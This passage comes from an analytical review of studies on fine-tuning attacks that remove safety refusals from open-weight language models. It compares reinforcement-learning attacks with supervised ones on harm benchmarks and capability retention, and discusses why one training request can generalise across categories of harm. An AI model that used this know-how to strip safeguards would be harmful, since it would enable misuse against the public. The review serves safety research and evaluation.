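Differences in style may explain some of the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues observed that after a supervised attack, models often kept their disclaimers, warning that an activity was illegal while still describing it. After an RL attack, the models answered as if the request were routine. Under the scoring guide, only answers that clearly ignore the usage policy get the top score, so a disclaimer could lower an answer's score without making it much less useful to an attacker.

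The RL attack's lead did hold up on other tests. Llama-3-8B reached 97% on both HarmBench and JailbreakBench after the RL attack, compared with 82% and 77% after the supervised one. The gap widened when both attacks used LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The supervised attack's average then fell from 85% to 64%, while the RL attack's fell only from 96% to 95%. Liu and colleagues also tried four methods of writing prompts to trick the original Llama-3-8B, and the best succeeded 70% of the time. These methods require an attacker to disguise every request, which isn't necessary with a retrained model.

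Feng and colleagues compared the RL attack with supervised attacks at three learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and a poor choice can make an attack look weak. The table shows the share of answers that BeaverDam-7B flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Test set | Before | Supervised attack (low, medium, high learning rate) | RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 14% | 23%, 38%, 40% | 46% |
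| Qwen2.5-3B | StrongREJECT | 9% | 33%, 65%, 65% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 8% | 23%, 38%, 44% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 6% | 30%, 66%, 68% | 79% |
| Ministral-8B | HarmBench | 22% | 43%, 43%, 44% | 57% |
| Ministral-8B | StrongREJECT | 20% | 69%, 65%, 71% | 84% |

The RL attack again did best throughout, but its lead over the best supervised attack ranged from 1 to 13 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead on HarmBench was four unsafe answers out of 400, which could easily be chance. On StrongREJECT, it was 33 out of 313.

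The Llama ratings show a more consistent difference. RL-attacked models averaged between 8.6 and 9.4 out of 10, while the best supervised attack on each model and test set averaged between 6.9 and 7.9. This suggests that the attacks differ more in how helpful the harmful answers are than in how many there are. The supervised attacks also generally made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so lost ability may explain part of the difference in helpfulness.

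### From one request to other kinds of harm

An attacker does not need to train on every kind of harm. When Liu and colleagues cut their 64 training requests to 10, the success rate on Llama-3-8B was still 89%.

Russinovich and colleagues reduced the training set to a single request, which did not explicitly ask for violence, illegal activity or explicit content. This raised the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench. The original model had refused every request in 25 of the 44 categories they plotted. After the attack, it complied with at least 60% of requests in every category, including many categories far removed from the training request. The figures for individual categories are rough because each category seems to contain only about ten requests.

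The change in gpt-oss-20b was larger than usual because the model started out safer than most. Averaged over all 15 models, the Sorry-Bench rate rose from 43% to 92%. The 43% starting rate is high partly because the test set includes categories such as medical and legal advice, which models often answer anyway. Even the original gpt-oss-20b complied with 70% of the requests for medical advice.

Scores on StrongREJECT were much lower. The single request raised gpt-oss-20b's score from almost zero to 46% and the average across models from 14% to 59%. The two test sets contain different requests, which may explain some of the gap. A model that has stopped refusing can also still give vague or incomplete answers, which get lower scores from an evaluator that grades each answer from 0 to 1.

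A larger training set raised scores mainly on StrongREJECT, where gpt-oss-20b reached 61% and the average reached 64%. On Sorry-Bench the average was 93%, almost the same as after training on one request, so one request was nearly enough to remove the refusals.

Russinovich and colleagues compared their method with two ways of editing a model's weights directly, but not with a supervised attack. Abliteration removes a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and TwinBreak prunes parameters linked to safety. For abliteration, they tested edited models that others had already published.

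On StrongREJECT, the RL attack with the larger training set averaged 64% and abliteration averaged 45%. Most of this difference comes from four Ministral models that abliteration had badly damaged. Without them, the averages are 62% and 58%. Abliteration scored higher than the RL attack on six of the 15 models, all from the Qwen and Gemma families, and on Qwen3-8B it did so on all five test sets. But the RL attack worked on every model.

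Harmfulness spread less readily in Microsoft's experiment with an image generator. Training on sexual prompts raised the share of harmful images for other sexual prompts from 56% to nearly 90%. The increases for violent and disturbing prompts were smaller and less consistent.

### Model size and replication

Larger models were not clearly harder to attack within the narrow range of sizes these groups tested. When Feng and colleagues attacked the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, BeaverDam-7B flagged 46% of its answers on HarmBench and 79% on StrongREJECT, almost the same as for the 7-billion-parameter version. In Microsoft's tests, Qwen3 reached 70% on StrongREJECT with 8 billion parameters and 67% with 14 billion. OpenAI cut gpt-oss-120b's refusals to nearly zero in its test, which suggests that the pattern continues at a larger scale. Liu and colleagues caution that their findings on models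 of 7 and 8 billion parameters may not apply to larger or closed models.

All four groups attacked Qwen2.5-7B and made it much more harmful, though each used its own reward, training requests and judge. Huang and colleagues' attack through Tinker is also a second successful attack on gpt-oss-20b. The basic finding is therefore unlikely to be wrong.

The evidence that RL attacks remove more safety than supervised ones is weaker. Only two of the four studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues, compared the two kinds of attack, using seven different models in their main comparisons. Their tables give one figure for each model and attack, and do not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Both groups also relied on automated judges for nearly all their scores. Those judges can recognise an answer that looks harmful, but they did not test whether the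 instructions would work.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models differ widely in how safe they are before an attack. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1, and according to Liu and colleagues it had no dedicated safety training. It already gave fully harmful answers to 29% of their requests, compared with 5% for Qwen3-8B. The RL attack raised both to about 95%, so it removed more safety from Qwen3-8B.

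Microsoft's StrongREJECT results with the larger training set show the same variety. They include two pairs of Ministral models, each with a chat version (Instruct) and a reasoning version.

| Model | Type | Before | After RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 36% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 34% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 14% | 70% |
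| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 0% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | Chat | 8% | 76% |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | Reasoning | 11% | 66% |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | Chat | 6% | 70% |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | Reasoning | 25% | 65% |

In both pairs, the reasoning version was more harmful than the chat version before the attack and somewhat less harmful afterwards. The same happened when Russinovich and colleagues trained on a single request. The reasoning versions may have kept a little more of their safety training, or they may just have been worse at producing a complete answer, and we can't tell which from StrongREJECT scores.

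Feng and colleagues also attacked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their StrongREJECT figure before the attack, 37%, is close to Microsoft's 36%, even though they used a different judge. Their figure after the attack is 70%, compared with Microsoft's 54%.

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether a chain of thought protects a model by attacking Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on and switched off. The attack success rate was 70% with the chain of thought and 92% without it. The reasoning seems to give a well-aligned model a chance to consider whether a request is harmful before it answers.

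This protection was only partial. Liu and colleagues raised the success rate with the chain of thought to 84% by modifying the attack, and to 94% with a stronger version. They use the 94% figure in their main results, so Qwen3-8B's result comes from a stronger attack than those for the other four models. The comparison between chat and reasoning models is also less even than it looks, because the same attack that nearly eliminated refusals in the chat models left Qwen3-8B refusing, or only partly answering, about three requests in ten.

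The attacks also changed what the models wrote in their chains of thought. Before an attack, a safety-trained model typically considered the ethics of a request there and decided to refuse. After a supervised attack, the model often answered with an empty chain of thought. After an RL attack, the model still reasoned about how to fulfil the request, but without mentioning whether it should. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the DeepSeek model but do not report how often each pattern occurred.

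## Does it keep a model's abilities better than a supervised attack does?

An attacker who wants help with a difficult task gains little from a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason. Feng and colleagues therefore treat keeping a model's abilities as a separate goal, alongside removing its refusals. Their paper and one by Liu and colleagues provide the main comparisons of how RL and supervised attacks affect those abilities. In both papers, RL attacks usually did little damage. Supervised attacks did serious damage to some models at some settings, but they did not lower the accuracy of either reasoning model that Liu and colleagues tested.

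### The trade-off in supervised attacks

Feng and colleagues tested each attacked model on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), harder competition maths problems (MATH), and multiple-choice questions from 14 academic fields (MMLU-Pro). The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Before | Supervised attack (low, medium, high learning rate) | RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 81.0% | 74.8%, 36.4%, 40.0% | 78.8% |
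| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 65.4% | 64.2%, 45.8%, 41.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU-Pro | 44.9% | 40.0%, 38.0%, 37.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6%, 33.2%, 49.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 70.4% | 70.8%, 61.0%, 52.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 57.2% | 57.1%, 49.6%, 45.8% | 57.1% |
| Ministral-8B | GSM8K | 73.0% | 74.2%, 70.4%, 43.2% | 75.0% |
| Ministral-8B | MATH | 52.0% | 49.2%, 41.4%, 25.6% | 52.6% |
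| Ministral-8B | MMLU-Pro | 42.6% | 38.6%, 35.8%, 38.0% | 41.4% |

The trade-off is clearest for Qwen2.5-7B. At the low learning rate, the supervised attack left the model's abilities almost intact but produced less than half as many unsafe answers on StrongREJECT as the RL attack. Higher learning rates closed most of that gap but cut the GSM8K score to between 33% and 49%. The RL attack lowered the GSM8K score by 0.2 points, which is one problem out of 500.

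Feng and colleagues conclude that the RL attack achieves a better combination of harmfulness and ability than any the supervised attack could reach. Their figures support this. The RL attack produced the most unsafe answers, and it left the model with a higher ability score in 26 of 27 comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B's MATH score at the low learning rate, where the RL-attacked model solved three fewer problems.

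The RL attack's advantage in preserving abilities depends on which supervised run it is compared with. Feng and colleagues say that the RL attack's performance drop was 25.2% smaller. This matches their table only at the medium learning rate, where models lost an average of 25.5% of their original scores after the supervised attack, compared with 0.4% after the RL attack. At the low learning rate, the average supervised loss was 3.9%, so the gap shrinks to 3.5 percentage points. The mildest supervised attack therefore preserved abilities nearly as well, and its main weakness was that it removed less safety from the two Qwen models.

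Ministral-8B doesn't show the trade-off. Its supervised runs were about equally harmful at all three learning rates, while its average ability fell as the rate rose. An attacker would therefore choose the lowest rate and lose about two points of ability on average. The RL attack was still more harmful and preserved more ability, but its advantage was smaller than the runs at higher rates would suggest.

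Some of the large drops on GSM8K probably overstate the damage. After the medium-rate attack, Qwen2.5-7B solved 61% of the competition problems but only 33% of the grade-school ones, although the original model scored much higher on the grade-school problems. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B, where a supervised attack cut the GSM8K score from 81% to 52% but the score on 500 MATH problems only from 29.4% to 28.4%. A model that could no longer do arithmetic should do badly on both. The attacks may have changed how the models answered short word problems, for instance by making them skip the working. At the high learning rate, MATH scores also fell sharply, so the loss of ability there looks real.

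### Smaller differences in reasoning models

Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over GSM8K and two simpler tasks, judging whether film reviews were positive (SST-2) and sorting news stories by topic (AG News). Each test had 500 items.

| Model | Before | Supervised attack | RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
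| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

The supervised attack lowered the two Llama chat models' scores by 12 and 14 points. It barely lowered the other three models' scores, and the DeepSeek model gained more than eight points after either attack. The model learned nothing about film reviews or news from either attack, so the original may have lost points for how it presented its answers. The RL attack also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score, by almost six points.

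The two attacks preserved the reasoning models' abilities about equally well. On Qwen3-8B, the RL attack's lead of 0.4 points amounts to six answers out of 1,500. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate answers to open-ended requests from 1 to 10, and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on this test after the RL attack. It scored 7.89 before any attack and 8.02 after the supervised one. For the RL attack, the paper's main results give 7.81, but another table gives 7.31 for what appears to be the same run. With fewer rollouts per request, the RL attack lowered the score to 6.33.

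These results are weak evidence about reasoning ability. Sorting news stories takes little reasoning, and GSM8K is easy for a model like Qwen3-8B. These averages would not reveal a loss that appears only on long, difficult problems. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a chat model, on the harder MATH problems. Feng and colleagues attacked only one reasoning model and did not run a supervised attack on it.

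Tests on harmless questions could also miss damage that matters to an attacker. Liu and colleagues saw empty chains of thought on harmful requests after supervised attacks, so a model might keep its score on maths problems but do worse on a harmful task that needs several steps of reasoning. That would favour the RL attack, but they did not measure how much the missing reasoning hurt the answers.

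A supervised attack can train Qwen2.5-7B on harmful answers without severely damaging its abilities, but the outcome depends heavily on how the attack is run. Feng and colleagues' attack at a medium learning rate lowered the model's GSM8K score by 56 points. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate with far fewer examples and updates, and the model's average accuracy over three tests, including GSM8K, fell by only 0.2 points.

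### Hazardous knowledge and WMDP-evil

Feng and colleagues also wanted to know whether attacked models could use specialist knowledge for harmful purposes. They started from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Many of its questions are neutral and could come from a student. They had a language model rewrite the questions so that the person asking stated a malicious purpose, while the correct answer stayed the same. They kept only the versions that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful, and called the result WMDP-evil.

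| Model | Before | Supervised attack (low, medium, high learning rate) | RL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 42.0%, 42.3%, 36.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0% | 30.4%, 52.1%, 11.8% | 65.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.6% | 29.8%, 24.2%, 25.2% | 50.1% |

Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The original models scored well below that, most likely because they refused many of the questions and a refusal earns no credit. If a model refuses a share $f$ of the questions and answers a share $a$ of the rest correctly, its score is

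$$s=(1-f)\,a$$

Suppose the original Qwen2.5-7B could answer 65% of the questions correctly if it never refused. A refusal rate of 77% would then give it a score of 15%, and removing every refusal would raise the score to 65% without making the model any more capable.

That explains the increase more plausibly than new knowledge does. The RL attack supplied no answers, its judge scored harmfulness and did not check facts, and the model's MMLU-Pro score stayed at 57%. Feng and colleagues write that the RL attack helps models give many more correct responses. The scores did rise, but they aren't good evidence of added expertise. Scores on the original, neutrally worded questions would help separate the two explanations, but the paper's tables do not include them.

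Refusals can't explain every low score. After the supervised attack at the high learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.8% on WMDP-evil, lower than before the attack, even though it had become far more willing to answer harmful requests. It could still answer multiple-choice questions, since it scored 46% on MMLU-Pro. Perhaps the malicious wording led it to write the kind of free-text answer it had learned from the attack instead of choosing an option. Its WMDP-evil score would then understate what it knew and exaggerate the RL attack's advantage.

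The test also poorly predicts whether a model will help with open-ended requests. Feng and colleagues attacked a version of Qwen2.5-7B protected with part of their defence. It gave unsafe answers to only about 1% of HarmBench requests and 2% of StrongREJECT requests, but scored 47% on WMDP-evil. Choosing one of four options is also much easier than planning or carrying out a complicated task. Feng and colleagues call the benchmark a preliminary attempt and say the field needs tests of whether models can execute such tasks.

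The paper summarises the results as a 50.1% improvement over the supervised attack, but elsewhere uses the same figure for unprotected models' gain under an RL attack. The figure matches the average relative improvement over the medium-rate supervised attack, calculated from the table. Much of that average comes from Ministral-8B, which scored 24% after the supervised attack, no better than guessing, and twice that after the RL attack. Compared with the best supervised run on each model, the average relative improvement is 37%, with leads of 8, 13 and 20 percentage points on individual models. These leads are still sizeable, though some of the difference may come from how the models presented their answers.

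### Was the comparison fair?

Feng and colleagues gave the two attacks equal computing time. This is a sensible way to compare the resources they need, but the models didn't receive equal amounts of training. An RL attack makes fewer updates in an hour because it spends part of its time generating rollouts. According to the paper's cost table, the RL attacks made 100 updates and the supervised ones 500. The gap may be even larger, because an appendix lists 15,000 request–answer pairs for the supervised attack, which would mean nearly 1,900 updates. That conflicts with the main text, where both attacks use the same data and the RL attack uses 4,000 requests. More updates give a model more opportunity to lose other abilities, especially at a high learning rate.

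The learning rates also complicate the comparison. Feng and colleagues report only one for the RL attack, the same as the lowest rate they report for the supervised attack. Higher rates can make an RL attack damage the model too. When Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate of their RL attack on Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate stayed at 97%, but accuracy fell to 55%, from 78% before the attack. At a still higher rate, both figures had dropped to zero by the end of training. The RL attack's good record of preserving abilities therefore depends on well-chosen settings.

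Liu and colleagues' figures were measured when each model was most harmful, but an attacker who also wanted to preserve the model's abilities might stop a supervised attack sooner. In one of their tuning runs on Llama-3-8B, a much shorter supervised attack succeeded on 75% of HEx-PHI requests and 87% of AdvBench requests, close to the 79% and 89% in their main results. They don't report that model's accuracy on ordinary tasks, so a supervised attack may be able to succeed about as often while reducing accuracy by less than 12 points.

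The supervised attacks also depended on answers from outside sources. Liu and colleagues used answers from an uncensored 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, and Feng and colleagues used those in BeaverTails, a published safety dataset. Poor or unfamiliar answers could damage a model in ways that better ones would not. Neither group compared sources of answers or tested whether adding ordinary examples to the harmful ones would protect the model's abilities.

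Results with LoRA matter particularly for hosted services because Tinker, one such service, uses it, as Huang and colleagues note. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the RL attack with LoRA left GSM8K accuracy at 88%, while the supervised attack left it at 50% or 35%, depending on the learning rate. On WMDP-evil, however, the RL attack's lead over the better supervised run shrank from 13 points to 4. Liu and colleagues found that abilities held up less well with LoRA. Average accuracy across their five models fell from 82% to 76% after the RL attack and to 73% after the supervised one, although both attacks needed many more passes through the data than without LoRA.

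Other studies show that RL attacks can preserve a model's abilities, but not that they do so better than supervised attacks. Russinovich and colleagues evaluated their 15 language models on six tests of general ability. According to UC Today's *Microsoft Uncovers ‘One-Prompt’ Trick That Breaks AI Safety Controls*, they tuned the attack for each model family so that scores stayed within a few percentage points of the original models' scores. An attacker would have to find settings that achieve this.

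Huang and colleagues trained agents on ordinary tasks, including a card game with arithmetic, household chores in a simulated home, and online shopping. When harmful requests were mixed in, the models became more harmful and averaged 68.0% accuracy on the ordinary tasks. With a defence that suppressed most of the harmful learning, they averaged 68.6%, so learning to comply with harmful requests hardly interfered with learning the tasks.

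Safety training also provides some indirect evidence. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), supervised safety training made reasoning models worse at reasoning, while RL improved both their reasoning and their safety. This matches Feng and colleagues' results on chat models, though a reward for safe answers may affect a reasoning model differently from a reward for harmful ones.

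## Why would reinforcement learning remove refusals and leave abilities intact?

An RL attack removes refusals and mostly preserves abilities, and these two effects may have different causes. Removing refusals doesn't require reinforcement learning, since supervised attacks and direct edits to a model's weights also do it. Reinforcement learning may matter more for preserving abilities, because it trains the model on its own answers. Researchers have tested this idea carefully in training on harmless tasks, but much less in harmful training.

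### Learning from its own answers

A supervised attack trains a model on compliant answers that someone else wrote, so it has to change the model's style and vocabulary as well as its willingness to help. An RL attack reinforces compliant answers that the model wrote itself, so it has less to change.

KL divergence can express the difference. Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy and $p$ the probability that it complies with a certain request. If a retrained policy $q$ always complies, then

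$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log p + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{comply})\big)$$

where $\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{comply})$ is the distribution of the original model's own compliant answers. The term $-\log p$ is the cost of complying at all, and every fully successful attack incurs it. The other term is the cost of complying differently from how the original model would have done it. It is zero if the retrained model gives the same compliant answers as before, in the same proportions, and has merely stopped refusing.

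Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. The proof requires mathematical conditions that a real language model may not meet. An attacker's judge also usually gives graded scores, which favour some compliant answers over others, so the theorem describes only a tendency. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports the other half of the argument, about supervised training, with a simplified classification model in which training on entirely correct examples still disrupted earlier learning, because the model also fitted the examples' style.

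Liu and colleagues measured how far each kind of attack moved a model from the original.

| | KL divergence, harmful requests | KL divergence, ordinary tasks | Entropy, harmful requests | Entropy, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 2.63 | 1.98 |
| After supervised attack | 0.18 | 0.13 | 2.96 | 2.36 |
| After RL attack | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.15 | 2.51 |

The divergence of 0.03 must be an average per token, because the total per response would be much larger for a model that has gone from refusing nearly everything to refusing almost nothing. If the original model complied 2% of the time, $-\log p$ alone is about 3.9 per response, which averages to 0.03 over 130 tokens. The opening words of an answer could account for most of the change, with the rest close to what the original model would have written once it had started complying. A longer answer also lowers the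 average for the same total change, so differences in answer length could explain some of the gap between the two attacks.

The RL attack evidently changed the model's output on general tasks, even if accuracy didn't suffer. Entropy on those tasks rose from 1.98 to 2.51, a larger increase than after the supervised attack. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the attack barely affected this output, though they also suggest that more varied output may even help on such tasks.

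After the RL attack, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was about 80% with a KL penalty and 81% without one, so the penalty does not explain the small divergence.

### What the controls in ordinary training isolate

Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training and RL, with dozens of settings for each, to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Among models that did equally well on the new task, the RL-trained ones kept nearly all of their performance on six other benchmarks, while the supervised ones lost a good deal.

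Unlike supervised training, GRPO trains on the model's own current answers and makes the bad ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by testing all four combinations on the science questions.

| | Learns from good answers only | Also learns from bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | Simplified REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
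| Answers from outside | Supervised training: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

The source of the answers made the difference, and learning from bad answers did not.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ruled out two more possible explanations using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO hardly changed how much the models forgot, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Plain REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's advantage calculation, taught the models less but caused about as little forgetting. Supervised training on an arithmetic puzzle lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on other tasks, two of which tested safety, by 36 percentage points, while GRPO training on the same puzzle did not lower it.

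They also found a problem for the simplest version of the on-policy account. Models still forgot a lot when trained on correct answers they had written before training began. By the equation above, these answers should be an ideal target, since they come from the original model's distribution. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. This suggests that the answers need to come from roughly the current model as it changes during training.

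Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends more on the trained model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, than on the training method. They argue that RL causes little forgetting because it keeps this divergence small. In a toy task with images of digits, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in language models.

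Other results fit this rule less well. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had drifted equally far by another measure, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. A small divergence seems to help a model keep its abilities, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

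RL might also damage fewer abilities than supervised training because it changes fewer parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. They found that RL had left 69% to 96% of the parameters effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised training. They suspect this is because RL trains the model on text close to what it would write anyway.

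Shenfeld and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. They traced the untouched parameters to the low-precision number format used in most training, which rounds very small updates away. When they repeated the training with a more precise format, the model performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. The number of changed parameters therefore probably reflects how small the updates were.

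The size of the updates matters in its own right. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied small models learning from larger ones and varied the source of the answers and the learning rate independently. The learning rate governed both forgetting and sparsity, and the source of the answers was not central to either. The same may be true of harmful training, since Feng and colleagues' supervised attack did little damage to abilities when it used the RL attack's learning rate. Much of RL's apparent advantage could therefore come from small updates, although the supervised attack at that rate also removed less safety than the RL attack did.

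RL can cause forgetting too. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the usual KL penalty measures drift only on the new task's data, so it protects old abilities only when those data resemble the old data. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

All of these controls come from harmless training. Liu and colleagues' divergence figures are consistent with the on-policy explanation, but neither of the studies that compared RL and supervised attacks varied only the source of the answers, so neither can isolate the cause.

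### Does safety training change only what a model is willing to say?

A small overall change to the model explains why abilities survive, but not why refusals disappear. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics, their safety and helpfulness declined together as the KL divergence grew. In contrast, after an RL attack, safety collapses while helpfulness stays roughly the same, so something must make refusals unusually easy to remove.

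One possible explanation is that safety training is shallow, changing which answer a model tends to give but not its ability to give the other. The KL equation suggests that such a change might offer little protection. Safety training that cuts the chance of compliance, $p$, from 10% to 1% raises $-\log p$ by only 2.3 for the whole response, and a further cut to 0.1% adds another 2.3. With each cut, an attacker may need ten times as many samples to find a compliant answer, but the distance the model then has to move grows slowly.

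Liu and colleagues argue that safety training gives only surface protection, because the models they attacked ended up about equally harmful whether or not they had received dedicated safety training. This evidence is weak because the attack succeeded almost every time on all five models, which left little room for a difference to appear. Qwen3-8B also needed a stronger attack to reach that success rate.

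They also plotted a safety landscape, which shows how safe a model remains when its parameters are shifted slightly in different directions. The original model had a large safe region. The supervised attack shrank this region and the RL attack nearly eliminated it, even though the RL attack had a much smaller KL divergence. This fits the idea that the RL attack changed the model little overall but changed what mattered for safety. But a two-dimensional plot covers only a tiny slice of the parameter space of a model with billions of parameters, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

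Stronger evidence comes from research that doesn't involve RL attacks. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which DPO taught a model to avoid toxic text without erasing its ability to produce it. The paper also notes that a model will often complete a harmful answer if someone else supplies the first few words. The model could not do this if safety training had removed its ability to answer.

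Their own experiment looked for the parameters that a model needs to write harmful answers. For each parameter $W$, they calculated

$$I(W) = W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},\qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{request})$$

A strongly negative score means setting $W$ to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers selected the parameters with the most negative scores, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. The zeroed parameters made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 out of 8 billion. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers disabled their refusals, and kept most of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. They could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it.

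Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of a separate mechanism that writes the answer. Removing either one left the other working. An RL attack would then only have to open the gate, because the model can already write the answer. That would explain how brief training can produce detailed harmful text even though the reward supplies no example answers.

But their results also show that safety training reorganises the model internally as well as adding a gate, even though refusals remain easy to bypass. The parameters for harmful answers were easier to separate from those for ordinary abilities in safety-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. In checkpoints from OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, a separation that did not depend on refusals appeared when preference training began. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the pruned models'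 ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues did not test an RL attack, so the gate account of such attacks is an inference from related experiments.

### Why one request can be enough

Microsoft's attack used a single training request, but it weakened refusals across nearly every category of harm. The simplest explanation is that a model refuses different kinds of request in much the same way, so weakening refusal for one kind weakens it for the others.

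Orgad and colleagues found that parameters identified from one type of harm, such as malware, were also necessary for others, such as hate speech. Pruning the parameters for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the rest. The selected parameters overlapped between harms but hardly at all with those for a trivia task. However, these parameters help the model write harmful answers, while an RL attack has to get past the refusal. The experiment therefore makes a common mechanism for refusal more plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

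Russinovich and colleagues estimated a small group of refusal directions, like the one that abliteration removes, in the original Gemma 2 9B and another group in the attacked version. They then removed or swapped these directions while the model was answering 42 harmful requests.

| Change to the model's internal activity | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove the original model's refusal directions | 28.6% |
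| Remove the attacked model's refusal directions | 61.9% |
| Replace the original directions with the attacked model's | 47.6% |

The attacked model's directions were still related to refusal, but they differed from the original ones by an average angle of 29 degrees. This suggests that the attack altered a general refusal mechanism without erasing it. The evidence is weak, since the difference between 28.6% and 47.6% is eight requests, and two estimates of the directions from the same unmodified model would also differ somewhat. Still, the test examines an RL attack directly, unlike the work on pruning.

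Another of their tests suggests that the attack changed more than the model's decision to refuse. They asked Gemma 3 12B to rate how harmful 100 requests were, from 0 to 9, before and after training on the single request. They calculated each expected rating by weighting each digit by the probability that the model gave it. The average fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. Ratings fell across categories, as would be expected if training had changed some notion of harm that the categories share.

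Russinovich and colleagues describe this as a shift in the model's internal perception of harmfulness. But a rating is an output, and training that discourages a model from objecting to a request could also discourage it from rating that request as very harmful. Ratings of harmless requests would help to show whether the model had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or had simply started giving lower numbers. With an average of 5.96, the model still rated many of the requests as fairly harmful, so a change in perception can't be the whole reason that it complied.

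Harmful behavior spread less between kinds of harm in their image generator, which gives some indirect support to the gate account. They suggest that a language model has already learned to produce most kinds of harmful text, so removing refusals exposes all of it at once. An image generator may never have learned some of the relevant visual concepts, or safety training may have partly suppressed the concepts themselves. Removing refusals would then not be enough to make it produce some kinds of harmful image. They did not test this explanation.

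### Reinforcement learning or the reward?

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study published by Amazon, Cho, Song and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) itself erodes refusals, using six Qwen2.5 models trained by RL on harmless mathematics or code problems. The rewards depended only on whether the answers were correct. On 1,418 unsafe requests, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RL. For two models that had instead learned mathematics from written solutions, it rose by 24.8 points.

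Their theory explains why the reward should matter. Suppose that training reweights the original model's responses, multiplying the probability of each by a weight $w$ that increases with its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If $s$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the change in the average safety of the model's responses to a request is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{old}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w]}$$

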